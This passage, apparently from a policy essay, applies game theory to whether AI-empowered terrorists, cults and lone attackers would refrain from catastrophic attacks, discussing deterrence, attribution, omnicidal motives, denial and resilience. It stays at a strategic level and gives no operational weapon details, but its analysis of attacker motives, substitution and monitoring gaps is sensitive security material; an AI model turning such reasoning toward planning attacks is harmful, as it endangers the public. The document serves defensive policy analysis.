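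The assumption that punishment is permanent matters much more. If punishment lasted only four rounds and a were 0.25, the expected loss before discounting would be 0.25 × 4 × 2 = 2, which equals the gain from attacking. Any player who discounts the future at all would then attack. A government that expects to negotiate with a group in a few years may find it hard to threaten punishment that lasts longer than that. The formula also assumes that the victim never punishes an innocent player. If the victim sometimes does, refraining is worth less.

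A series of bombings fits this model better than a single catastrophe. An epidemic that killed millions could change what both sides want and what they can do, so the next round would be a different game.

### Attackers whom repetition does not restrain

If δ = 0, the left-hand side of the attribution formula is zero, while attacking still brings a gain of 2, so the player attacks even if identification is certain. A person who expects to die in the attack and cares about nothing afterwards has a δ of 0.

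A known final round has a similar effect. Neither player has anything to lose by attacking in that round, so both attack. Because both will attack in the last round regardless, they gain nothing by refraining in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A group that knows when the army will storm its last stronghold may be in a similar position.

When the chance of attribution, a, is close to zero, even very patient players may attack. With a discount factor of 0.95, a group refrains only if it sees at least a 5.3% chance of attribution. This problem would hardly arise in a game with only two players, because a victim who recognised an attack would know who was responsible. A low chance of attribution implies that there are other suspects or that the attack could pass for an accident or a natural event, and both may be true of an epidemic.

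Repetition also fails to sustain restraint if a player prefers mutual ruin to mutual restraint. Suppose that P is 4 instead of 1, while T, R and S stay the same. Then R − P is −1, so the left-hand side of the formula is never positive and can't reach 2, whatever the discount factor. This player prefers the threatened punishment to peace. The game is also no longer a prisoner's dilemma, which requires both players to prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. Some apocalyptic groups may have preferences like these.

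### Who is the second player?

The obvious opponent for an armed group is the state. In this game, the group attacks by causing a catastrophe and the state attacks by launching an all-out military campaign. The state may well be tempted to destroy a group that has stopped fighting. It is less clear that the group would be tempted to attack a restrained state, because a payoff of 5 assumes that the army would keep holding back after a catastrophe. An anonymous group might avoid retaliation for some time, but an identified one would soon be fighting for its survival. An identifiable group may therefore not be tempted at all, and ordinary deterrence describes its position better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

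Armed groups sometimes say they will show restraint if their enemies do. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaida might reply with chemical and nuclear weapons if America used them first. "We have the weapons as deterrent," he added. This may reveal little about al-Qaida's intentions, because a group without such weapons can easily promise to use them only in reply. In May 2003, a militant Saudi cleric also gave religious approval for using weapons of mass destruction on large numbers of American civilians.

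Unspoken bargains between groups and host governments are a better example. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) reviews research on arrangements in which a terrorist organisation operates freely in a country as long as its attacks do no damage there. Both sides benefit while the arrangement lasts, so each has a reason to keep to it. But the group can still attack other countries, and the host's tolerance undermines their efforts to stop it. A contagious weapon would put the arrangement at risk, because the group could not be sure of keeping the disease out of the host country.

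#### Rival armed groups

A prisoner's dilemma can also arise among groups that would all suffer from the same crackdown. Suppose each of ten groups would gain 5 units of prestige from an attack. Every attack leads to a crackdown that does 20 units of damage, spread equally across the ten. The attacker suffers only 2 units of that damage, so it comes out 3 ahead by attacking, whatever the others do. But if all ten attack, each gains 5 and loses 20.

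This resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from others' contributions but would prefer not to contribute. The temptation to attack grows with the number of groups. With only three, an attacker would suffer 6.7 of the 20 units of harm and would do better to refrain.

A catastrophic attack would probably change these numbers. The crackdown would be far larger, and governments would try to direct it at whoever was responsible. If the attacker's own share of the damage exceeds the prestige it gains, refraining is the better choice even in a single round. The dilemma therefore better explains why rival groups carry out ordinary attacks that harm them collectively than it predicts whether they would cause a catastrophe.

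*Terrorism and Game Theory* (2010), a paper by Chlebik, a master's student in public policy, models two cells of one terrorist organisation. If the cells compete for prestige and sponsors' money, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each cell gets 5 when both attack and 0 when neither does, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If an attack mainly draws soldiers towards the cell that carried it out, each does better by refraining, whatever the other does. Chlebik chose the payoffs to illustrate these possibilities, so the models aren't evidence of which one describes real groups. But they show that two cells with the same ideology could behave in opposite ways depending on how their sponsors and enemies respond.

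#### Target governments

Sandler and Arce's clearest prisoner's dilemmas are between the governments that terrorists might attack. In one example, the United States and the European Union must each decide whether to strike first at terrorists who threaten both. Each strike adds 4 to both their payoffs but subtracts 6 from the payoff of whichever carries it out.

| | EU strikes | EU waits |
|---|---|---|
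| US strikes | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| US waits | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

The United States and Europe each do better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither strikes, although both would gain if both struck. Different assumptions produce a different game. If the United States is the terrorists' favourite target and gains 8 from its own strike, it strikes whatever Europe does, and Europe waits. If each would lose more than 2 when neither strikes, at least one strikes. If a strike works only when both take part, they may strike together, or both may wait because neither trusts the other to join in.

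They use "deterrence" to mean defensive measures, such as fortifying an embassy, which is narrower than the usual meaning. A visible defence can make attackers give up (deterrence by denial), but it can also lead them to switch to another weapon, target or method when one becomes harder or more expensive (substitution). After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, for example, terrorists moved from hijackings to kidnappings.

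Substitution can cause governments to spend too much on defence, because each gains by making its neighbour the easier target. Sandler and Arce call this a "deterrence race". Sharing intelligence could make the race worse if governments use what they learn to divert attacks to one another. Sandler and Arce suggest that heavy protection at home helps explain why almost all attacks on American targets in the years before September 11 happened abroad, where the United States had less authority to prevent them.

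Another of their models is closer to catastrophic attacks. It assumes that Britain and the United States can be certain of preventing a "spectacular" attack only if both go after the terrorists. Going after them is expensive, and each government would rather protect itself and leave the work to the other. The United States, as the likelier target, acts alone as long as this reduces the expected damage by more than it costs, but the attack might still succeed. For ordinary attacks, action by either country is enough, and both act because going after the terrorists is cheaper than guarding every possible target.

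These payoffs are illustrative too, but the problem they describe could easily arise with AI. A government that pays for strict controls on dangerous uses of AI also protects other countries, and attackers may turn to systems from places with weaker controls. This helps to explain why governments might leave attacks easier to carry out than they need to be, but it doesn't give attackers a reason to hold back.

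### Chicken, stag hunt and deadlock

The prisoner's dilemma is only one possible ranking of the four outcomes. Three other games fit some attackers better.

| Game | Ranking, from best to worst | What to expect | Actors it may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Attack alone; both refrain; refrain alone; both attack | One side gives way, or neither does and both suffer | Criminals and insurgents who use threats to extort money or concessions |
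| Stag hunt | Both refrain; attack alone; both attack; refrain alone | Restraint if each trusts the other enough | Political groups and insurgents that want a truce to last |
| Deadlock | Attack alone; both attack; both refrain; refrain alone | Attack | Apocalyptic groups and lone attackers who want deaths |

The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. For an extortionist, "attacking" means refusing to back down and "refraining" means giving way. A criminal gang that threatens to shut down a city's hospitals wants the ransom. Carrying out the threat would gain it little and would set off a manhunt. Chicken is probably the closest match to the argument that catastrophe would ruin attackers too.

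In chicken, making mutual attack more ruinous makes attacks less likely but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the payoffs are 5 for attacking alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for refraining alone and −100 if both attack. In some equilibria one player always gives way, but in another each attacks at random about 2% of the time, so both attack about once in every 2,650 rounds. A player may also try to win by appearing reckless or by making it impossible to back down, which could cause a catastrophe that neither side wanted.

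A stag hunt is a game of trust in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either might leave to chase a hare. A player in this game attacks only out of fear that the other is about to, not to exploit a peaceful opponent. This fear is worse when a player who waits too long would be destroyed. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to each player, attacking alone 3, mutual attack 1 and refraining alone 0. A player should refrain if there is at least a one in three chance that the other will. If refraining alone is instead worth −100, because the player would be wiped out, the player needs to be about 98% sure that the other will refrain.

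One side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side worried about what the other feared. An insurgent group that wants peace may prepare a catastrophic weapon in case the army attacks, and the army may attack because it has heard about the weapon. Reassurance is likely to help in this situation, while a harsher threat could make an attack more likely.

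Neither remedy can work in Deadlock, because the attacker prefers to attack whatever the other side does and doesn't regret the result. Many people fit none of these games, because they would rather not attack even if everyone else did. That is probably true of most profit-seeking criminals when it comes to mass murder.

### Mutual assured destruction

The Cold War may be weaker evidence than it seems that players in a prisoner's dilemma can learn to hold back. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and neither struck. But according to *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015), Schelling began by assuming that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted peaceful coexistence, which made their situation a stag hunt. Because neither could be sure of the other's intentions and a mistake would have been disastrous, he then modelled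 the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is assumed to prefer conquest. He hoped that a solution to this worst case would provide a blueprint for peace, according to *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), the book that contains Amadae's chapter.

Schelling's solution was for each side to keep weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. This removes the dilemma by changing the payoffs. Attacking a restrained opponent might once have been worth 5, but it may be worth −100 if retaliation is certain, so each side does better to refrain if the other does. Amadae thinks that such weapons, together with SALT I, the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons, had removed any trace of a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments still competed for advantage under the threat of a shared disaster, which made their relationship more like a game of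 chicken.

Retaliating after a first strike had landed would kill millions of civilians without saving anyone at home, so critics found the threat to do so immoral and irrational, and therefore not very credible. Amadae argues that this problem was especially acute for President Jimmy Carter, because few people could believe that he would order retaliation. In 1980 he approved a strategy of preparing to fight and win a long nuclear war. *Prisoners of Reason* recounts that in the same year the philosopher Gregory Kavka recommended that the United States instead make clear that it intended to cooperate in avoiding one. In game theory terms, Kavka wanted the Soviet Union to see that it was in a stag hunt.

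The comparison with non-state actors fails mainly because mutual assured destruction requires two players who can identify each other and who both have a great deal to lose. The economist Sandeep Baliga makes the point about identification in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*. Experts suspected the Chinese government of the computer intrusions known as Titan Rain, but rogue civilians or another country could have been responsible.

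In one respect, though, a threat against a non-state actor is easier to believe. A government that retaliates against a cult needn't fear that the cult will destroy its cities in return. Retaliation may also prevent further attacks, so the government has a reason to act even after deterrence has failed. This advantage helps deter attacks only if the government can locate the cult and the cult wants to survive.

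### Many possible attackers

Nuclear deterrence during the Cold War depended mostly on the decisions of two governments. If AI makes many people capable of a catastrophic attack, restraint has to work on all of them. Suppose that 10,000 people are capable and that each has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

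If each of 100,000 capable people independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 63%. To keep it at 1%, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 10 million. These rates are invented. Experts' estimates of how often capable people would try are very uncertain, and an attempt may fail.

The number of capable people may grow. Technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), and better access to information could help with both. The article compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people by its count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. If such help moved a small cell from the first scale of attack to the second, the result would be terrible, but still well short of a catastrophic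 attack.

The number of attempts may not grow as fast as the number of capable people. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* explains that terrorist groups tend to keep using methods that work, because a failed innovation wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the organisation. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. This is good evidence about organisations that want reliable results, but it is less informative about someone who thinks a bomb would kill too few people.

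An average can also hide who the dangerous people are. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 would never attack, while the other ten each have a 1% chance of trying in a given year. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one attempt that year is almost 10%. Making threats more frightening to the 9,990 would not reduce that chance.

Attackers' decisions may not be independent either. Suppose a war or a widely copied attack makes everyone ten times as likely to try in one year out of ten, and nobody tries in the other nine. With 10,000 capable people, the average annual chance of at least one attempt falls from 9.5% to 6.3%. But in a year with any attempts, the chance of more than one rises from about 5% to 42%, so governments might have to deal with several disasters at once.

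Attribution can also make one attacker's decision affect another's, even if they have never met. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a government that faces several potential attackers and wants to punish only the guilty one. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the government suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. Suppose that two groups look equally suspicious, that the government punishes each with a probability equal to its suspicion of that group, and that we ignore the risk of a group being punished for the other's attacks. Each group then needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to refrain in the repeated game above. If the first group becomes three times as active, suspicion of the second falls from 50% to 25%, and the second needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

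Suspicion can easily fall on the wrong party. In 1998, American investigators initially blamed Iraq for attacks on military computer networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics using internet addresses in North Korea, a convenient suspect because of its reputation.

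Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in attribution, such as reducing false alarms, strengthen deterrence, while others can weaken it. For instance, if a government detects more attacks but can't tell who carried them out, the extra information may make it less willing to retaliate. They also find that a government able to commit in advance should sometimes retaliate less after an attack whose origin is especially unclear.

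Their advice on whom to threaten differs from Trager and Zagorcheva's suggestion of concentrating on the most dangerous group. In the model, a government should direct additional threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to trace or because they respond most to the prospect of retaliation. If these adversaries attacked less often, attacks by others would be easier to attribute. A lone attacker who expects to die would still not respond to these threats. Having fewer other suspects would help investigators find his accomplices, but it would not give him a reason to stop.

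## Attackers who want deaths rather than concessions

In the 1970s, the RAND researcher Brian Jenkins argued that terrorists want many people watching, not many people dead. This is probably the best-known reason to expect restraint from groups that could kill on a large scale. In *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*, Schmid (1999) calls Jenkins's claim a truism that would be reassuring only if it were true of every group. The record at the time mostly supported Jenkins. Few terrorist attacks had killed even a hundred people, and the deadliest on Schmid's list, a 1978 arson attack on a cinema in Abadan, Iran, killed 477.

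Schmid doubted that the pattern would last. He listed eight things that had held terrorists back from weapons of mass destruction, including unfamiliarity with the weapons, lack of money, fear of a government crackdown and fear of alienating supporters. Some of these were weakening, since Aum Shinrikyo had set a precedent and groups that sold drugs had plenty of money. Terrorists also no longer automatically claimed their attacks. Some may have stayed silent to avoid retaliation, but a group that never identifies itself can't demand anything in return for stopping. This suggests that not all of them were trying to bargain.

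### How an audience restrains a group

A group with a coercive goal depends on other people. Its target must be able to grant what it wants and believe that the violence will then stop. Its supporters supply money, recruits and hiding places, and some will leave if they think the group has gone too far. The group also needs something left to threaten, and once it has caused the worst disaster it can, it is in a similar position to a kidnapper who has killed the hostage.

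Suppose a bombing that kills ten people would raise the chance of negotiations from 10% to 20%, while an epidemic that kills 100,000 would reduce it to zero. A group that wants negotiations would gain from the bombing but would be better off doing nothing than starting the epidemic. An attacker who wants deaths, and values each one equally, would value the epidemic 10,000 times as much as the bombing. This attacker has no supporters to lose, and the government has no concession to offer or withdraw.

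In *Terrorism and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat to the United States*, Lowther extends the argument about audiences to terrorists in general. He expects an attack with such weapons to harden American resolve and leave American policy unchanged, so he thinks even seemingly irrational terrorists would be reluctant to carry one out. But he defines terrorism as a tactic for achieving political objectives, so his conclusion covers only attackers who have political objectives and is little help in estimating how many attackers have none.

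The restraint also depends on what a group's supporters object to. Supporters who would be horrified by deaths in their own region may care much less about deaths abroad, or about damage that kills few people directly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report on biological threats from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a scenario in which terrorists spread a crop disease to disrupt an enemy's food supply. A group with a coercive goal might find this easier to justify to its supporters than a human epidemic, although the economic damage could be enormous.

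### Franck and Melese's four moves

In *Exploring the structure of terrorists' WMD decisions*, Franck and Melese (2004) built a game around the difference between wanting deaths and wanting concessions. According to *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), most recent models start with the government defending its targets or attacking the terrorists, who then respond. Franck and Melese's game starts one step before the government's move.

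The group moves first and decides whether to acquire weapons of mass destruction (WMD) or keep to conventional weapons. WMD could do more damage and make a greater impression, but they are expensive and leave the group more exposed to counter-terrorism. The government then chooses between defensive measures, such as protecting likely targets, and disruptive ones, such as raids on the group. The group then decides whether to attack with the weapon.

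The last move in the game is random. The attack may fail to do the intended damage. If it succeeds, the group's audience may be impressed, alienated or unmoved. The probabilities depend on the weapon and on the government's countermeasures.

A player in such a game has to start from the last move and reason backwards. In a simplified version, the value of attacking is

e × [D + (i − a) × A]

Here e is the chance that the attack does its intended damage, and D is how much the group values that damage. The variables i and a are the chances that an effective attack impresses or alienates the audience, and A is how much the audience's reaction matters to the group. Franck and Melese distinguish "political" groups from "fanatic" ones, which are more likely to treat damage as a main objective. In the formula, political groups have a high A, and fanatic groups have a high D.

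Suppose, using invented numbers, that an effective WMD attack has a 10% chance of impressing the audience and a 60% chance of alienating it. Suppose also that a conventional attack does a tenth of the damage and is 10 percentage points more likely to impress the audience than to alienate it.

| | Political group | Fanatic group |
|---|---|---|
| Value of WMD damage (D) | 10 | 100 |
| Importance of the audience (A) | 100 | 10 |
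| Value of an effective WMD attack | 10 − 50 = −40 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Value of an effective conventional attack | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

If conventional attacks work 90% of the time, they are worth 9.9 to either group. Ignoring the expense of acquiring the weapon, the fanatic group prefers WMD once the weapon has more than about a 10% chance of working. No improvement in the odds would persuade the political group, because it fears a successful attack. It can foresee this at the first move, so it has little reason to acquire the weapon except as a threat. AI that made such attacks more reliable could therefore change the fanatic group's choice but not the political group's.

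Franck and Melese conclude that political groups are less likely to use WMD, even if they have them, because they fear alienating their audience. This is persuasive as long as the audience would be alienated. If the probabilities in the example were reversed, so that the audience was impressed 60% of the time, an effective attack would be worth 60 to the political group, and it might well go ahead. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a group is political, whose approval it wants, and what those people would tolerate.

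### A game fitted to data

In *Terrorism risk and optimal policy response*, Mohtadi and Weber (2019) model a game in which attackers can substitute between conventional attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) ones, and the government decides how much to spend on defending against each. They used records of terrorism to estimate how difficult each type of attack is, how much effort attackers make and how likely an attack is to succeed. They also estimated the distribution of deaths, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that most attacks kill few people or none and a very small number account for a large share of all deaths.

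In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, CBRN attacks are less likely and harder to carry out than conventional attacks, but deadlier. Mohtadi and Weber find that the extra deadliness outweighs the extra difficulty, so the best split of government spending favours defence against CBRN attacks.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates of rare events. In a later paper, *Catastrophe and Rational Policy*, Mohtadi and Weber (2021) point out that some heavy-tailed distributions have no mean. A government then has no average number of deaths to compare with the cost of preventing them, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. They find American counter-terrorism policy rational where a Weibull distribution, which does have a mean, fits the data best. AI could also change the difficulty of CBRN attacks, and the 2019 estimates come from a time when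 it gave attackers little help. If such attacks become easier, the model implies more of them and a stronger case for defending against them.

### Who would want everyone dead?

The most extreme mass-casualty goal is to end humanity or civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask who could want this, since it would destroy the attackers and everyone they might hope to influence. They think it almost certain that, among roughly 8 billion people, at least a handful of individuals will want to exterminate humanity out of despair, delusion or a private belief system. For groups, they look for ideologies that several people could share, and find three plausible candidates.

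The motive with the clearest record is *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples include Aum Shinrikyo and Heaven's Gate, an American group that hoped for salvation from extraterrestrials. Most people with apocalyptic beliefs prepare for the end and wait for someone else to bring it about. The members of Heaven's Gate, for example, killed themselves in 1997 but attacked nobody else. The danger comes from the few who think they must start the destruction themselves, as Aum's leader did.

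*Extreme environmentalism* holds that humans must die out so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button that would kill millions of people. Such a remark is weak evidence of what someone would do, because making it requires no work and carries no risk. Some extreme environmentalists also want much less than human extinction. Theodore Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial civilisation, although this would kill a great many people. But at least one group, RISE, acted on its aim of killing most of humanity.

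*Strong negative utilitarianism* is the view that morality consists of minimising suffering, which seems to imply that painlessly ending all life would be good. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" who would do this. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no non-state actor that has explicitly adopted the view. Someone who wanted to minimise suffering would also need to be almost certain of killing everyone before attacking, because an epidemic that killed half of humanity would leave billions of sick and grieving survivors.

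In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines that everyone on Earth has a "doomsday button". To press it, a person would have to be both suicidal and what Torres calls omnicidal, meaning that they want everyone else dead. Neither North Korea nor al-Qaida meets both conditions, because both want to change the world and still be part of it. Even suicide bombers usually die so that their group can survive.

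Torres's five categories of dangerous agent include ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", people with private grievances. Torres finds the idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because there may be so many of them. The main example is the two students who killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres thinks they would have pressed a button that would kill everyone, because it would have been the ultimate way to show others who was in charge. This would be hard to confirm, and the explanation is partly self-defeating because nobody would be left to show. Killers who want fame or revenge need survivors, so they may want a very large massacre without wanting extinction.

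In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) classifies such attackers by their aims, which are largely independent of their motives. These aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a global or apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Attackers who want a war pose an unusual problem for deterrence by punishment because they hope for retaliation, especially against the wrong country. Accurate attribution could frustrate them, which a threat to retaliate cannot do.

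An attack can be catastrophic without coming close to causing extinction. Someone who wants to kill 10,000 strangers needn't be suicidal or want everybody dead. Al-Qaida wouldn't press a button that killed everyone, but it carried out the September 11 attacks. So even if only a handful of people want to kill everyone, the number who would welcome thousands of deaths may be much larger.

### Can such people work together?

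Kallenborn and Ackerman find some reassurance in the difficulty of forming a group. They judge that a group could cause extinction much more easily than one person could, but that its members would mostly need to share the motive. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and excitement, but few of these reasons would lead someone to accept extinction.

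If one person in a million wanted to exterminate humanity, there would be about 8,000 such people. If one in a thousand of them had the necessary skills, there would be eight, scattered around the world and with good reason to hide their intentions. If AI gave the skills to one in ten, there would be 800, and they might not need to find each other. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the difficulty of finding capable accomplices depends on the number of people an attack requires.

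A group can also avoid the problem by keeping members ignorant of the plan. A technician who believes he is preparing for self-defence doesn't need to share his leader's hopes for the apocalypse. But people who don't know the plan can't help correct it, and some may leave or talk when they find out.

Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded in 2023 that terrorists were very unlikely to destroy civilisation, but that AI might lower the barriers considerably. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic was judging the models' abilities, and practical laboratory skill remains a serious obstacle. Its judgement is still a reason to put less weight on the difficulty of finding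 accomplices.

### Mixed goals and desperate groups

Most groups care about both the damage they cause and how their audience reacts, and the balance can shift. Schmid thinks desperation is the main thing to watch. In November 1995, Chechen separatists reportedly left a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told a news agency where to find it. The year before, their leader had reportedly threatened to give two nuclear weapons to Libya unless the United States recognised Chechnya's independence. These acts were coercive, since a group that only wanted deaths would not have revealed where the container was. But a movement that expects to lose everything has less reason to hold back, and some members may come to prefer revenge.

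Schmid's most alarming case is a plan by Biafran scientists to explode a radiological device in Lagos during the Nigerian civil war of 1967 to 1970. The material supposedly disappeared on its way through Portugal. The evidence is thin, since his source was a woman who had been married to one of the scientists. Schmid recommends that governments offer desperate groups an alternative before they reach this point, and this advice doesn't depend on the Biafran story being true. Offering an alternative raises V, the value of refraining in the deterrence formula. It could work well for a losing separatist movement, but it would do nothing to deter someone who doesn't want a settlement.

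### Attackers who expect to be spared

Fear of the weapon itself cannot restrain people who think it will not reach them. RISE planned to repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries, and Aum's leader taught that only members of the sect would receive mercy in the apocalypse. Evidence might change the mind of someone relying on something practical, such as a remote shelter, but it is much less likely to persuade someone who expects divine protection.

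Some attackers might hope for a weapon that harmed only particular ethnic groups. In 1999, Schmid cited a British Medical Association panel that thought such weapons could exist within ten years. More than 25 years later, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still consider them extremely challenging to develop, partly because neighbouring populations with the bitterest history are often among the most genetically similar. An attacker who counted on such a weapon would probably endanger his own people, but his belief that they were safe would remove his restraint as effectively as if they really were.

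Attackers who expect to survive the catastrophe give the authorities some advantages. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that RISE needed the Earth to remain habitable, which ruled out some kinds of catastrophe. People who plan to live in the new world also have something to lose if the police arrest them before it arrives. Threats of punishment afterwards are less useful, because these attackers don't expect any government to be left to carry them out.

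### What can still influence them

Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *Ecology of Terror Defense*, argue that threatened retaliation can't be the main way to contain terrorists. But a mass-casualty attacker still cares whether the attack will work. Schmid's inhibitors include the fear that an unfamiliar weapon might fail, which applies to attackers who want deaths at least as much as to those who want concessions.

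Slowing an attacker's preparation also prevents some attacks, even if it never makes them impossible. Suppose that each month of preparation brings a 5% chance that the authorities discover the plot or the attacker gives up. A two-year project then has about a 29% chance of reaching the day of the attack, compared with 74% for a six-month project.

AI could shorten the preparation for an attack. In an exercise with beneficial aims that Anthropic ran for its June 2026 models, a pair of general biologists spent about sixteen hours on a task that expert graders thought could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Designing an experiment is only part of the work, and a chatbot can't remove the time that laboratory steps take. But faster planning could still matter, because people have lost interest or made a mistake that someone noticed during months of study and planning.

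Fear of ridicule is a less certain deterrent. An attacker who wants to be remembered may dread looking incompetent, and officials can avoid describing failed plotters as masterminds. Schmid warns that exaggerating the threat makes these weapons more attractive to people who thrive on attention. The Columbine attack is a reason for doubt, because the shootings made the attackers notorious even though their main plan failed when their propane bombs did not explode.

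### Resilience as denial

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a broader strategy for biological threats, which they call "deterrence by resilience". The United States would become so good at limiting and recovering from outbreaks that attackers would lose confidence in achieving anything. The measures include safety rules for advanced AI models, screening of synthetic DNA orders, constant wastewater monitoring for new diseases, reserve manufacturing capacity, and prototype vaccines that companies could adapt quickly.

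Reducing the harm an attack causes is a form of denial in Snyder's sense, although it has been presented as an alternative to denial and punishment. It is better suited than threats to deterring attackers who want mass casualties. If someone values an attack by the number of deaths, a vaccine that prevents most of the deaths also removes most of the attack's value to them.

The lone attacker in the earlier example valued success at 100, had a 50% chance of it with AI's help, lost 1 in preparation and valued refraining at 1. If resilience measures such as faster detection and vaccines prevented 90% of the deaths, the attack would still be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and he would go ahead. He would also go ahead if safeguards instead reduced his chance of success to 10%, because the attack would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. With both measures, the value falls to 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, less than the 1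 he gets from refraining, so he refrains. This supports the emphasis on combining several defences, and shows how much defence is needed to deter someone who places so little value on refraining.

A government that announces a monitoring system may discourage an attacker, but it may also show him what to avoid. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues rely on resilience mainly to deter states, which can get around controls on commercial suppliers, but they think such controls may work against less sophisticated non-state actors. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, consider denial insufficient by itself, because attackers can hide weapons work within legitimate science and the effects of an attack may be delayed or ambiguous. That is a good reason for governments to improve intelligence and attribution as well, but against an attacker who is willing to die, these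 help mostly by making an early arrest possible.

Resilience is also worth having even if it deters nobody, because better monitoring and faster vaccines would help against the next natural pandemic. Covid-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths.

### Deterrence for states, restricted access for terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the problem by type of actor. For states, it proposes a version of mutual assured destruction called mutual assured AI malfunction. A government that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. This deterrent requires a large, visible project and a government that wants to protect it.

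They don't extend the threat to terrorists. Because "rogue actors are less predictable", they argue that governments should limit what these actors can do instead of trying to influence their intentions. This approach is based on controls for enriched uranium and chemical weapon ingredients. Governments would track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, and developers would protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. AI companies would detect and block dangerous requests.

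A stronger reason for this division than unpredictability is that restrictions on capability work without anyone having to know which users are dangerous. A company that won't help anyone make a biological weapon denies that help to insurgents, cultists and lone attackers alike. Unpredictability is only part of the case, because an insurgent group that governs a province may be quite predictable and easy to threaten.

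The comparison with uranium is limited because anyone can copy a model's weights. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that a developer who publishes weights has no effective way to take them back, and they cite an estimate that only 3% of specialised biological AI models have any safeguards. Chip tracking makes it harder for a terrorist group to train its own advanced model, but does much less to stop it from downloading and running a capable one.

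### Does denial only move the attack elsewhere?

An attacker who finds one route blocked may take another, as hijackers did when airports installed metal detectors. In Franck and Melese's model, groups that find the government's disruptive operations too effective may carry out more conventional attacks. Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticize "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for every type of emergency at once, for not explicitly considering how terrorists will respond. Unlike a virus, an attacker may look for gaps in a monitoring system.

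The benefit of blocking one method of attack depends on the attacker's next-best option. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people with a biological weapon, an average of 1,000 deaths per attempt. If better controls lead him to try a bombing with a 50% chance of killing 20 people instead, the average falls to 10, a 99% reduction. But if he can switch to another catastrophic method with a 0.8% chance of killing 100,000, the average falls only to 800. Denial is therefore most valuable when it covers all the methods that could kill on this scale, including those that no one has yet used.

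Attackers can also move to a less protected country. A bombing there would leave the better-defended country unharmed, but a contagious disease would probably reach it anyway. A government that pushes a biological attack abroad therefore gains little more than time to prepare.

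## Controlled experiments on restraint, anonymity and AI assistance

It is hard to tell from history why an attacker held back. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one condition, such as secrecy or ability, and keep the rest the same. They can't do this with mass murder, but they have studied safer substitutes. Economists have studied games in which people can betray a partner or destroy a partner's money, which mainly show how people respond to the threat of punishment. AI researchers have measured how much chatbots help beginners do difficult biology tasks.

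### Repeated games with real people

In theory, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can restrain each other if they care enough about later rounds. Experimenters can't make people more patient, so they vary the chance of another round. After each round, a random draw decides whether the same two people play again. A 75% chance of continuing serves as a discount factor of 0.75, and the game then lasts four rounds on average.

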